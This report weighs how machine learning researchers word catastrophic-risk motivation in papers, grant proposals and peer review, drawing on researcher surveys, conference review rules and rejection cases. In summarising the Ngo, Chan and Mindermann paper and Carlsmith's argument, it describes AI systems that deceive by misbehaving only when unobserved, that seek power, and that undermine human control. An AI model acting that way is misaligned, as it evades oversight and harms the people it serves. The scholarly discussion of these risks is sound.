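# Stating catastrophic-risk motivation in machine learning papers, grant proposals and peer review

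## What the choice is and who reads the result

Some machine learning researchers choose their problems because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wrote that the wish to reduce this risk motivates much AI safety research. When these researchers write a paper, propose a workshop or apply for a grant, they usually have to include a motivation statement, a passage explaining why the work is worth doing. They can give the risk of catastrophe as the reason, give a more immediate reason that is also true, or give no reason.

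### The risk and the words for it

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is the wider class of very large-scale harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) counts existential risk as a subset of it, and gives as examples several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population and still allow recovery, and "existential" for those that don't allow recovery. Readers may therefore disagree about whether a sentence about catastrophic risk includes extinction.

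"Loss of control" is vaguer still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible; some experts think the outcome could be as bad as extinction. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a classification whose mildest degree, "deviation", covers low-severity events that people can easily interrupt. An author can therefore use the term to signal concern without saying how many people might die.

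The argument for concern goes roughly like this. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and act in pursuit of goals, and there will be strong incentives to do so. Alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend, will be much harder than producing a system that merely looks good enough to deploy. Power is useful for almost any goal, so some misaligned systems will seek it at people's expense. If they are capable enough, they could disempower humanity for good, and that would be an existential catastrophe. This is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, which he dates to 2070 at the latest, as Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out. (Other routes to extinction run through accidents and misuse, for instance an engineered pathogen, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI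 Existential Risk* (2025) treats misaligned goals as the more prominent concern in the literature.)

Thorstad doesn't accept the argument. He grants that power helps with many goals but denies that an agent will therefore want it badly enough to disempower everyone else. He points out that money would help him with most of his own goals, yet he still wouldn't rob a bank. Other sceptics expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that present systems already use limited abilities to undermine human control in certain scenarios. A nine-page paper about one experiment won't settle these disagreements, which is a large part of the author's difficulty.

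### One study, four motivation statements

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced it in a video game. They trained an agent with a reward for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level, even though the reward had been correct throughout.

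An invented study could show the same failure in an office assistant built on a language model. A team trains the assistant to put each document in the folder the user asks for, and rewards it for exactly that. In the training data, the requested folder always happens to be the one the user opened last. When users in the tests ask for a different folder, the assistant still handles the menus and permission prompts without trouble, but it puts the documents in the last-opened folder.

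The team could introduce this result at any of four levels of explicitness:

| Level | Sample motivation statement |
|---|---|
| Extinction named | "A far more capable system that kept its skills and pursued the wrong goal in this way could cause human extinction." |
| Catastrophe or loss of control named | "In more capable systems, failures of this kind could lead to a catastrophic loss of human control." |
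| Only a present-day failure named | "Assistants now handle users' files, and competent misfiling is harder to notice than a crash." |
| No motive given | "We measure how often a filing assistant chooses the last-opened folder when the user requests another." |

All four sentences fit the same experiments, and the methods and results would not change by a word.

Papers on goal misgeneralization vary across these levels, sometimes within one document. In their abstract, Langosco and colleagues mention only an agent that might navigate to the wrong place, but later in the introduction they discuss human disempowerment and AI systems that escape human control. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, put catastrophic risk in the abstract and open the introduction with a system that disempowers humanity. The word *disempowerment* falls between levels because it describes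 what Carlsmith counts as an existential catastrophe without referring to deaths. In its related-work section, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls getting systems to generalize as intended "a perennial challenge for deep learning", a description any reviewer in the field would recognise.

Authors recast their work when catastrophic risk motivated it but they describe it as a current technical problem and don't mention the catastrophe. The technical problem can still be a real reason to do the work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to study goal misgeneralization that doesn't depend on any view about extinction: a system with a better model of the world may plan more competently towards the wrong goal, so ordinary improvements can make the problem worse.

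### From submission to decision

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, whereas researchers in most sciences publish mainly in journals. Two of the largest conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Authors submit a complete paper by a fixed date. In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) limits the main text to nine pages, requires authors to omit their names, and tells reviewers that they need not read the supplementary material. Authors therefore have to put most of the motivation in the abstract, a one-paragraph summary, or in the introduction, where they set out the problem and their contribution.

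The abstract can affect who evaluates a paper. ICML (2026) has area chairs, the senior reviewers who weigh a paper's reviews and recommend a decision, bid on papers from the abstracts, and it uses those bids, among other things, to assign papers. Reviewers bid too. An abstract that mentions extinction could attract people who work on the subject and put off others, or it could attract someone keen to reject the paper.

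Those reviewers are largely fellow competitors. For 2026, ICML required authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper in return for having it reviewed, so the filing study may well go to someone who has never read the argument above. Reviewers score soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6 (ICML, 2026). A motivation statement bears on at least two of these scores, significance (whether the problem is important or relevant) and soundness (whether the evidence supports the claims). A sympathetic reviewer might give a higher significance score because of a sentence about extinction, while a strict one might give a lower soundness score because nothing in an experiment on misfiled documents directly supports that sentence.

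The authors then answer the reviews in a written rebuttal. At ICML the exchange has three turns (rebuttal, reviewer's follow-up, authors' follow-up) of at most 5,000 characters each. NeurIPS does not let authors submit a revised paper at this stage. They can defend an unpopular sentence or promise to cut it, but the reviewers still judge the original submission.

The area chair then reads the reviews and the discussion, writes a meta-review and recommends acceptance or rejection to a more senior chair. ICML requires at least three reviews and tells area chairs to go by what the reviews contain, not just by average scores. An area chair can therefore discount a reviewer who objects only to the motive, if the area chair has time to notice. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* (2026) describes one area chair handling 16 papers and finding the workload hard. *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes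 a NeurIPS pilot that could help, in which area chairs write a first meta-review before the authors respond, so that authors have some idea which criticisms matter. The NeurIPS (2026) schedule for the evaluations and datasets track, which follows the main track's timeline, gave authors their reviews on July 22, until July 27 to respond, and a decision on September 24.

After acceptance, NeurIPS gives authors one more page and lets them edit the title and abstract, as long as the new versions don't differ substantially from the old. An author could perhaps use the page to say more about catastrophic risk, but couldn't rewrite the abstract to focus on it. The final version must also include a list of funders, which reviewers never see. If the list includes a foundation known for its work on existential risk, later readers may infer a motivation that the introduction left out.

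Journals work more slowly than conferences and usually have no deadline. An editor reads the submission first and can reject it before any reviewer sees it, called a desk rejection, because the topic or tone doesn't suit the journal. (Conferences desk-reject too, mostly for breaches of format or anonymity.) Otherwise, the editor picks reviewers for their expertise and can ask for a revision, often more than once, so an author may negotiate the wording of a motivation statement over months. Some venues combine features of both. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024) describe two-month reviewing cycles for computational linguistics conferences.

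Grant review differs from both because the work doesn't exist yet. Reviewers or a foundation's staff judge a plan, a budget and the applicant's record, and without results they rely more on the case for why the work matters. Proposals also compete with each other for a limited sum, whereas a paper is judged mainly against a standard. The applicant usually knows who the reader is. A public agency may send the filing study to general computer scientists, while a foundation set up to reduce existential risk will want to know how misfiled documents relate to that risk.

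### What is at stake at each level

Naming extinction looks like the option most likely to get a submission rejected. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, who dismisses existential risk from AI as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". A reviewer who shares her opinion could easily object on those grounds, and some authors report having met this objection. A reviewer could also raise Thorstad's more specific objection that no existing example of goal misgeneralization comes close to the degree of failure that the argument for catastrophe needs, and that many of the examples depend on very simple systems.

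Mentioning catastrophe or loss of control is a milder version of the same bet. Authors can now cite international reports that use these terms, which makes the stated motivation look less like a personal conviction. Readers may still ask how a misfiled document leads to a catastrophe.

The present-day level avoids that question but raises another. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's behaviour improved greatly when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. If misfiled documents are the whole problem, a reviewer can reasonably ask why anyone should care about a failure that a little more variety in the training data might fix. An author who has stated the larger worry can answer that in complex tasks nobody may know in advance which accidental pattern the system has learned, and that with a powerful enough system there may be no second attempt. The motive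 affects what counts as a good result, so leaving it out can change how the work is judged. With no motive stated at all, the filing study's case for significance is at its weakest, and only readers who already know the field will see why the team did it.

People who work on catastrophic risk look for papers that bear on it, and an explicit sentence helps them find the filing study and build on it. The phrase "AI safety" can also suggest the motive to some readers, whether or not that is welcome, because *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) collects definitions of the term that put catastrophic or existential risk at the centre. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) treats this association as a problem: if people take AI safety to be mainly about existential risk, researchers who came to it from other directions may feel shut out. An essay in Noema calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and argues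 that researchers can reduce whatever risk there is by working on tangible problems. Someone who holds that view conceals nothing by using the present-day sentence.

At least one workshop has offered money for stating the motive. *neurips ml safety workshop 2022* (2022) announced $50,000 for best papers and another $50,000 for papers that adequately explained how the work related to existential risk from AI. The filing study could have won a share of the second sum only by naming the risk. Effects on careers are harder to predict. A publication record that states the motive plainly should help with a safety team or a sympathetic foundation, and it might hurt with a hiring committee that shares Whittaker's opinion, but both are guesses about particular readers.

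### What kinds of evidence there are

Authors' own accounts are the most direct evidence of why they write what they write. In a note for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, Dan Hendrycks explained that he and his coauthors had used systems theory to motivate work on inner optimization (roughly, a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal) because they expected that motivation to "be more convincing to others". This is good evidence that the choice was deliberate, but not that it worked. People who write publicly about such decisions are also not a random sample.

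Published reviews show reviewers' objections in their own words, but they underrepresent rejected papers. ICML began publishing reviews only in 2025, for accepted papers and for rejected ones whose authors opt in, and NeurIPS has a similar rule. The reviews in which a motivation statement hurt a paper most are therefore the most likely to stay private.

Comparing versions of a paper can show that the wording changed, but rarely why. The paper by Langosco and colleagues is an exception. An earlier version used the term "objective robustness failure", and they explain in a footnote that they took "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues. Without the footnote, a reader could easily have assumed that a reviewer had prompted the change.

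Surveys measure what researchers believe about the risk, but a reviewer who believes in it can still want the sentence about it cut. Calls for papers show what organisers say they welcome, which is weak evidence of how several overworked reviewers will score a given submission.

To isolate the effect, an experimenter could send each reviewer the filing study with one of the four sentences, chosen at random, and compare the scores. NeurIPS's program chairs already run randomized experiments on the review process, so this one is plausible.

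## What machine learning researchers say they believe about the risk

Authors who give catastrophic risk as a motivation for their work are guessing how a few reviewers they don't know will react. Surveys of people who publish at machine learning conferences can improve that guess, because the conferences recruit most of their reviewers from the same group.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. According to the project's *FAQ* on its methods, the surveyors write to every author they can reach from a set list of venues. The list was originally NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 they expanded it to five conferences and one journal.

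Each respondent answers one of three versions of the main question, chosen at random. In the general version, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version covers only outcomes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third covers only the next 100 years. All respondents also answer a separate question about how likely "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" are.

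| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | somewhat above 15% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% on two questions, 10% on one |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% on three questions, 10% on one |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% on the general version |

AI Impacts published its 2024 results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the surveyors wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. On the general version of the question, the median doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The doubling probably overstates the change in opinion.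 People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and with only 51% at 10% or above, a modest shift in answers from 5% to 10% could have doubled the median.

Portfolio also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues on the list. This makes the survey less representative of the whole AI industry, but it matters less for this report, because people who don't publish at a conference are also less likely to review for it. The omission may still matter for some opinions. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which draws on 25 interviews, academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth in AI capabilities.

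So the typical respondent doesn't regard extinction or something comparable as a fantasy, but the same people worry more about other things. When asked about the next thirty years, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread was cause for substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. This appears to be the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, whose 4% response rate AI Impacts compares unfavourably with its own. The two results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes.

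The 2024 answers were nearly two years old when they appeared. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a newer but small poll, in which the trade outlet Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible.

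### Objections to the surveys

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) summarised the 2023 results. A reader objected to the 15% response rate, arguing that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress", that it pays respondents about $50 each, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey. Its best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about extinction.

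Some people may refuse the survey because they dislike this sort of research. AI Impacts cites a tiny informal poll that suggests they could be 10% of non-respondents, a figure it thinks is too high. At 10%, they would make up 8.5% of everyone it contacted in 2023. If all of them had answered zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the true median would lie at about the 45th percentile of the existing answers, which AI Impacts says is still 5%. The median therefore looks fairly robust to such refusals. People who refuse the survey can still review papers, though, which is a separate problem for authors.

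Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports criticism of how the 2023 survey framed the question and of its focus on speculative risks. AI Impacts responds that it asks about extinction in several ways to catch framing effects, and that the answers are similar. It also says that half of respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction.

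A result from Karger and colleagues (2023) is harder for AI Impacts to answer. They gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. AI Impacts replies that this is a single result, and that someone who meant 0.0001% but wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. That is a reasonable argument that respondents didn't write "5%" by mistake, but it doesn't show that they hold a stable 5% belief that they would apply in peer review. AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts inconsistent and unreliable.

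The survey question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and there is some evidence that respondents put only a small part of their probability on everyone dying. Citing the survey in a motivation statement as proof that researchers see a 10% chance of *extinction* would misreport it.

Some critics also suspect that the surveyors want to please their funders. AI Impacts says that it has little reason to do so because money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents to reduce bias. Outsiders can't easily check whether funding has been easy to find. The fixed questions and random assignment are better protection because they make it harder to steer the results from one year to the next.

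### How much of the argument they know

A person's estimate of the risk doesn't show whether they know the reasoning behind it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested for that knowledge directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses, about 10%. Two thirds of the respondents were academics. About 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came through a fellowship that Field attended, so the sample probably leans towards concern.

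Respondents rated how well they knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence" and "scalable oversight". Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as power, and it is central to Carlsmith's argument. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people in charge of them.

| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it fairly well or well |
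|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |

(Field's abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence. His detailed results give 21% as the share who knew it fairly well or better, which is a less startling finding.)

Among academics, 70% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard of it but knew no more. A motivation statement that uses the term without explaining it will probably confuse most academic reviewers, whatever they think about extinction. "Alignment" is a safer term, though nearly a third of academics didn't know much about that either.

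Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about the risk have more reason to read about it. A hostile reviewer may therefore already know the argument.

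Field's respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements. Most (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same respondents answered both items, at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible, and a reviewer who holds both might well support research on goal misgeneralization and still ask the authors to tone down the introduction.

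### What they think their colleagues believe

Authors write with reviewers in mind, but they may misjudge what those reviewers believe. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of mistake among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, they asked respondents for their own opinions and for predictions of how the respondents as a whole would answer.

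Researchers split almost exactly in half on the importance of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks). They greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, are useful and that larger models can solve real-world problems. They underestimated support for linguistic structure and interdisciplinary science. They may have mistaken the most visible views in the field for the most common ones.

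These gaps concern research methods, so applying the finding to catastrophic risk is an analogy. Social psychologists call the mechanism pluralistic ignorance. Here, authors who believe that most reviewers would object to a sentence about extinction would delete it. A newcomer reading a year's papers would then find few such sentences and conclude that few people in the field worry about extinction. A reviewer who privately agrees with the author might also recommend cutting the sentence, to protect the paper from objections they expect from other reviewers. The author would see only the recommendation and assume that this reviewer disagrees too.

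If one reviewer in ten would mark a paper down for mentioning extinction, a paper with three randomly chosen reviewers has about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting at least one such reviewer. An author who wrongly believes that half of all reviewers would do so puts the chance at about 88% (1 − 0.5³), and has a much stronger reason to keep quiet.

But 27% matters when one low score can get a paper rejected. An author who judges colleagues' views correctly might still leave out the sentence about catastrophic risk, so its absence from published papers doesn't prove that authors have misread the field. An author also needs to know how many reviewers are hostile enough to give a low score, which a median doesn't show. The well-publicised AI Impacts figures may also have corrected some false impressions since 2022.

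### Which texts they found compelling

Vael Gates and Collin Burns tested what machine learning researchers think of writing about AI risk. About 28 randomly selected authors from three leading conferences rated each text on a seven-point scale for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it (Gates, 2022, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*).

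A series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had the highest combined rating, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by the NLP researcher Sam Bowman, then pieces by the AI researchers John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Respondents tended not to like an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard, and they liked Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI even less. In their comments, they asked for empirical evidence and for pieces written by AI researchers, and complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and a focus on existential risk.

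Gates and Burns concluded that researchers prefer technical material written for them, usually by a fellow researcher. Several commenters on the post suspected, more simply, that researchers preferred Steinhardt's posts because they make no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mention alignment, which left less to disagree with. On this view, an article unrelated to AI risk could have won, and the survey should have asked whether each text changed the reader's mind. Another commenter thought the author's status explained much of the result and proposed showing the same texts under different names.

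Gates's own talk counts against the simpler explanation, because it deals with alignment and existential risk throughout and still did well. But this evidence is uncertain. Respondents probably knew that Gates was running the survey and hadn't yet paid them, although Gates replied that they criticised the materials freely. They may also have liked the talk more because it was about what researchers like them believe.

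The complaint about changing minds matters less for someone writing a paper. An author only needs to avoid putting a reviewer off, not to persuade them about extinction, so liking and agreement are sensible things to measure. The larger problem is that the texts also differed in author, length, style and subject, and there were too few raters to separate the effect of mentioning extinction from the effects of those differences.

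Field's survey included a similar test that randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages to read. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and one was an ordinary news article that avoided AGI and existential risk. Respondents rated an excerpt by Russell most favourably, but none of the passages shifted opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Still, if reading Russell for several minutes hardly changes researchers' opinions, two sentences in an introduction are unlikely to. Neither test varied the stated motive in an otherwise identical paper, so neither measured how many points the sentence would add or subtract.

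### Why belief in the risk may not help the paper

A reviewer who would tell AI Impacts "10%" could still object when the study of the filing assistant names extinction in its first paragraph. AI Impacts asks for a guess about the future of humanity and expects no evidence for it, whereas ICML's soundness score depends on evidence, however worried the reviewer is. One of Field's respondents, asked what was wrong with the passage they had just read, wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events," a complaint that someone with a high estimate of the risk could also make.

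The reviewer may also accept the risk but doubt that this study reduces it. A 10% chance of catastrophe makes research on the right problem very valuable, but every paper that claims a connection to the risk can cite the same figure, so it isn't evidence that this one has found the right problem. To persuade such a reviewer, the paper would have to explain why competent misfiling resembles the failure feared in more capable systems.

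Support for safety research in general is also a poor predictor of how reviewers will respond to a paper motivated by extinction risk. In the 2024 survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more safety research, but many may have been thinking of misinformation or manipulation, which were among their greatest reported worries. Reviewers with those worries in mind could reasonably ask why the introduction discusses extinction.

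A reviewer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% can still accept that the authors care about the risk and judge the filing study on its results, as long as the paper doesn't present the experiment as proof of that risk.

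## What reviewers and editors have objected to, and the replies

A few authors have publicly described their rejections in more specific terms than any survey. The most detailed record concerns an alignment paper that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected in 2023 and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted for 2024.

### One paper at two conferences

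In August 2022 Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, posted the first version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* on a forum as an introduction for people who already knew machine learning. He wrote that AGIs "will likely" pursue goals that people would find very undesirable. He then turned it into a paper with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, and in the preprint they wrote only that AGIs "could learn" such goals.

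They argue that because developers train language models partly on human approval, a model that understands its own situation could learn to misbehave only where it expects nobody to notice. It could also acquire goals its developers didn't intend and carry them into new situations. Since power helps with most goals, it might then seek power once deployed.

The three submitted the paper to ICML. *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a mocking Reddit thread from spring 2023, preserves Ngo's description of the decision. ICML accepted position papers, which argue for a view and don't mainly report new results, but it told the authors that their key concerns were too "speculative" and that the paper was "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a blog essay about the paper, adds that the reviewers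 liked it but the chair vetoed it. If this second-hand report is right, the authors could have answered every reviewer well and still been rejected, because the chair's objection decided the outcome.

The Reddit thread also mentions a tweet suggesting that one line in the abstract, about how misaligned AGIs "might irreversibly undermine human control over the world", had hurt the paper's chances. The abstract of the version ICLR accepted has no such line, but a later preprint, which cites work from 2024, still has it.

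| | ICLR version | Later preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, according to the abstract | The "technical difficulty" of giving hypothetical AGI systems aligned goals | AGIs that could learn goals in conflict with human interests |
| Loss of human control in the abstract | No | Yes |
| How AGIs might gain control of "key levers of power" | Appendix | Main text |
| Review of research directions | Appendix | Main text |
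| Risks that could "threaten human civilization" | Introduction | Introduction |
| Power-seeking AGIs as an "unacceptable risk" | Main text | Main text |

The offending sentence summarised two parts of the paper, the part on how AGIs might gain control and the review of research directions. Both are in appendices in the ICLR version, whose main text ends on page nine. The authors may have run out of room and then cut the abstract to match, rather than removing the sentence to get the paper accepted.

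Other differences between the preprint and the ICLR version do suggest that they had sceptical reviewers in mind. In the preprint they "speculate" that AGIs could gain enough power to threaten humanity, a sentence missing from the ICLR main text. The ICLR version also has a note saying that their contribution is mainly conceptual analysis, "as is typical for ICLR position papers".

They had also added evidence by testing GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, on questions about its own architecture and training. It answered 85% correctly. ICML had complained of too little established technical work, and the tests address that complaint more directly than a shorter abstract does. The paper also went to a different conference, with a different chair and reviewers, after a year in which GPT-4 may have made AGI a more ordinary subject. Because so much changed at once, nobody can tell from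 this case whether the wording mattered.

The last two rows of the table may be the most useful to an author deciding what to write. ICLR published a paper whose first page mentions a threat to human civilization.

### Eight rejections in economics

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, works through scenarios of economic growth and existential risk under transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as deeply as industrialisation did. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) Growiec says that audiences at conferences and seminars received the paper well. Journals rejected it without review seven times. Another journal then sent it to two reviewers, but also rejected it.

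He gives the reason for only one of the desk rejections. Futures, an interdisciplinary journal on possible futures, replied that the results were of potential interest but the topic was outside its scope. The referees gave more substantial reasons. Both said the paper lacked empirical or factual support, and one called the probabilities highly subjective. The same referee found the definitions of alignment and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) too abstract. Another objection was that the paper treated an AI takeover as irreversible, which seemed "overly absolute".

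Growiec's replies are sarcastic but have some substance. He says the probabilities have to be subjective because there are no past extinctions to count. His main argument doesn't depend on a particular number, since in most circumstances even a very small chance of extinction would justify spending more to reduce it. On the definitions, he replies that nobody can say how to put alignment into practice because it hasn't been solved.

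He thinks journals prefer empirical papers and that the idea of extinction scares editors away. The referees' comments fit the first explanation. To support the second, he cites a general tendency to deny death, but that could explain the rejection of almost any paper on extinction, good or bad.

Economists do publish on the subject. Growiec himself mentions an invited volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, and a warning about existential risk that the economist Chad Jones published in a leading journal. A reader who replied to Growiec had got about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review, after many rejections.

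### Rules of thumb for dismissing the risk

An editor can desk-reject a paper without following its argument, and some reviewers probably don't follow it closely either. In 2019 David Krueger, in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, set out eight rules of thumb that would lead a busy machine learning researcher to dismiss the risk:

- The people who worry about it aren't experts.
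- Past alarms about new technology have mostly been false.
- Nobody can describe concretely how the disaster would happen.
- The idea comes from science fiction.
- No test could prove it wrong.
- It is too extreme.
- It doesn't fit what researchers see when they train their own systems.
- It is too far off to prepare for.

Krueger believes in the risk and thinks several of these reactions rest on misunderstandings, but he accepts that people need such rules because nobody has time to examine every alarming claim. A commenter who described himself as a senior safety researcher complained that some of the rules were straw men that Krueger himself didn't believe. The editor of the Alignment Newsletter partly disagreed, writing in a comment on *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* that six of the eight rules, all but those about non-experts and science fiction, made him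 distinctly more sceptical even though he knew the arguments. So a reviewer who writes "not testable" or "too extreme" may already know the subject.

Some of the rules are outdated. In 2019 a researcher could say that the systems in the lab were "dumb as doorknobs", but hardly anyone who works with current models would say so now. The AI Impacts surveys also make it hard to claim that only people outside the field worry about catastrophic risk.

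Krueger estimated that he had spent 100 to 400 hours discussing existential risk with machine learning researchers, and he advised making clearer and more modest claims. He argued only that advanced AI raises the chance of extinction by a non-trivial amount, such as 1%. He talked about how unpredictable the future is and hardly mentioned his own estimate of the risk. He reported good results, but this is one person's impression, and only three people came to the session where he tried out the full argument.

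The advice still makes sense for a paper, because an author who writes "could" and means 1% has much less to defend than one who writes "will likely". But as one reply to Krueger pointed out, researchers usually stop agreeing at the claim of a non-trivial increase, so even a modest number still needs an argument.

The objections to the two papers, together with Krueger's rules, fall into five kinds.

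### Outside the venue's scope

Every conference and journal limits what it publishes. An editor who returns a theoretical model because the journal prints only field studies has not judged the model. ICML's criteria, as quoted in the Reddit thread, allowed "theoretical or empirical" submissions, and Ngo's paper was arguably neither. Under the same criteria, reviewers had to consider how far authors had objectively established their results "and/or" how much impact the results could have. Ngo could have replied that potential impact was enough on its own, but he would then have needed to persuade the chair that concerns the chair considered speculative might matter a great deal.

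Growiec has a better case against *Futures*, since a journal about possible futures should have room for a paper that compares several. Perhaps the editor meant that the journal doesn't publish formal economic models. That would be a fair reason, and more useful to the authors than the one given.

Authors can reduce the risk of a scope objection by asking an editor in advance or by citing papers on the same subject from the same venue. Some conferences now have a separate track for position papers, which helps with conceptual work. The hypothetical study of the filing assistant shouldn't face this objection, because ICML routinely publishes experiments on language models. A reviewer may have a good reason to dislike its sentence about extinction, but that sentence doesn't put the paper out of scope.

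### No empirical support

Reviewers have objected that catastrophic-risk motivation is "speculative", "subjective" or "not testable". A commenter on Krueger's list distinguishes two ideas that reviewers tend to conflate here. The first is that good research depends on quick feedback, which is hard to get about an event that can happen only once. This concern kept the commenter out of the field for years. The second is that people should trust only claims that someone has already tested. That standard can't work for claims about the future, or when the test itself would be disastrous.

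Whether an objection to a paper is fair depends largely on what the paper claims to have shown. If the filing study claimed that its results demonstrate a path to extinction, a reviewer would be right to mark it down. If it mentioned a possible catastrophe only as the reason for choosing the problem, the sentence saying so would need a short argument and a citation, and the study's authors could point out in a rebuttal that none of the results depends on that motivation.

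Ngo, Chan and Mindermann tried to answer the objection in advance with a section defending what they call pre-formal conjectures. They argue that nobody can formally verify how a neural network will behave, that new abilities can appear with little warning, and that fast progress makes it risky to wait. These are good reasons for a conference to publish informal analysis, but they apply equally to a badly argued paper, so they don't answer a reviewer who finds a particular step weak.

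The GPT-4 tests are a better answer because they give reviewers specific results to dispute. In one, GPT-4 had to judge whether news articles could have been part of its training data, and it was right every time. The paper presents this as an early form of the ability to tell training from deployment, which a deceptive system would need. It also says that the test covered only whether the model could recognise text from outside its original training data. This falls far short of showing deception, but it provides evidence for one step in an argument that ICML had considered speculative as a whole.

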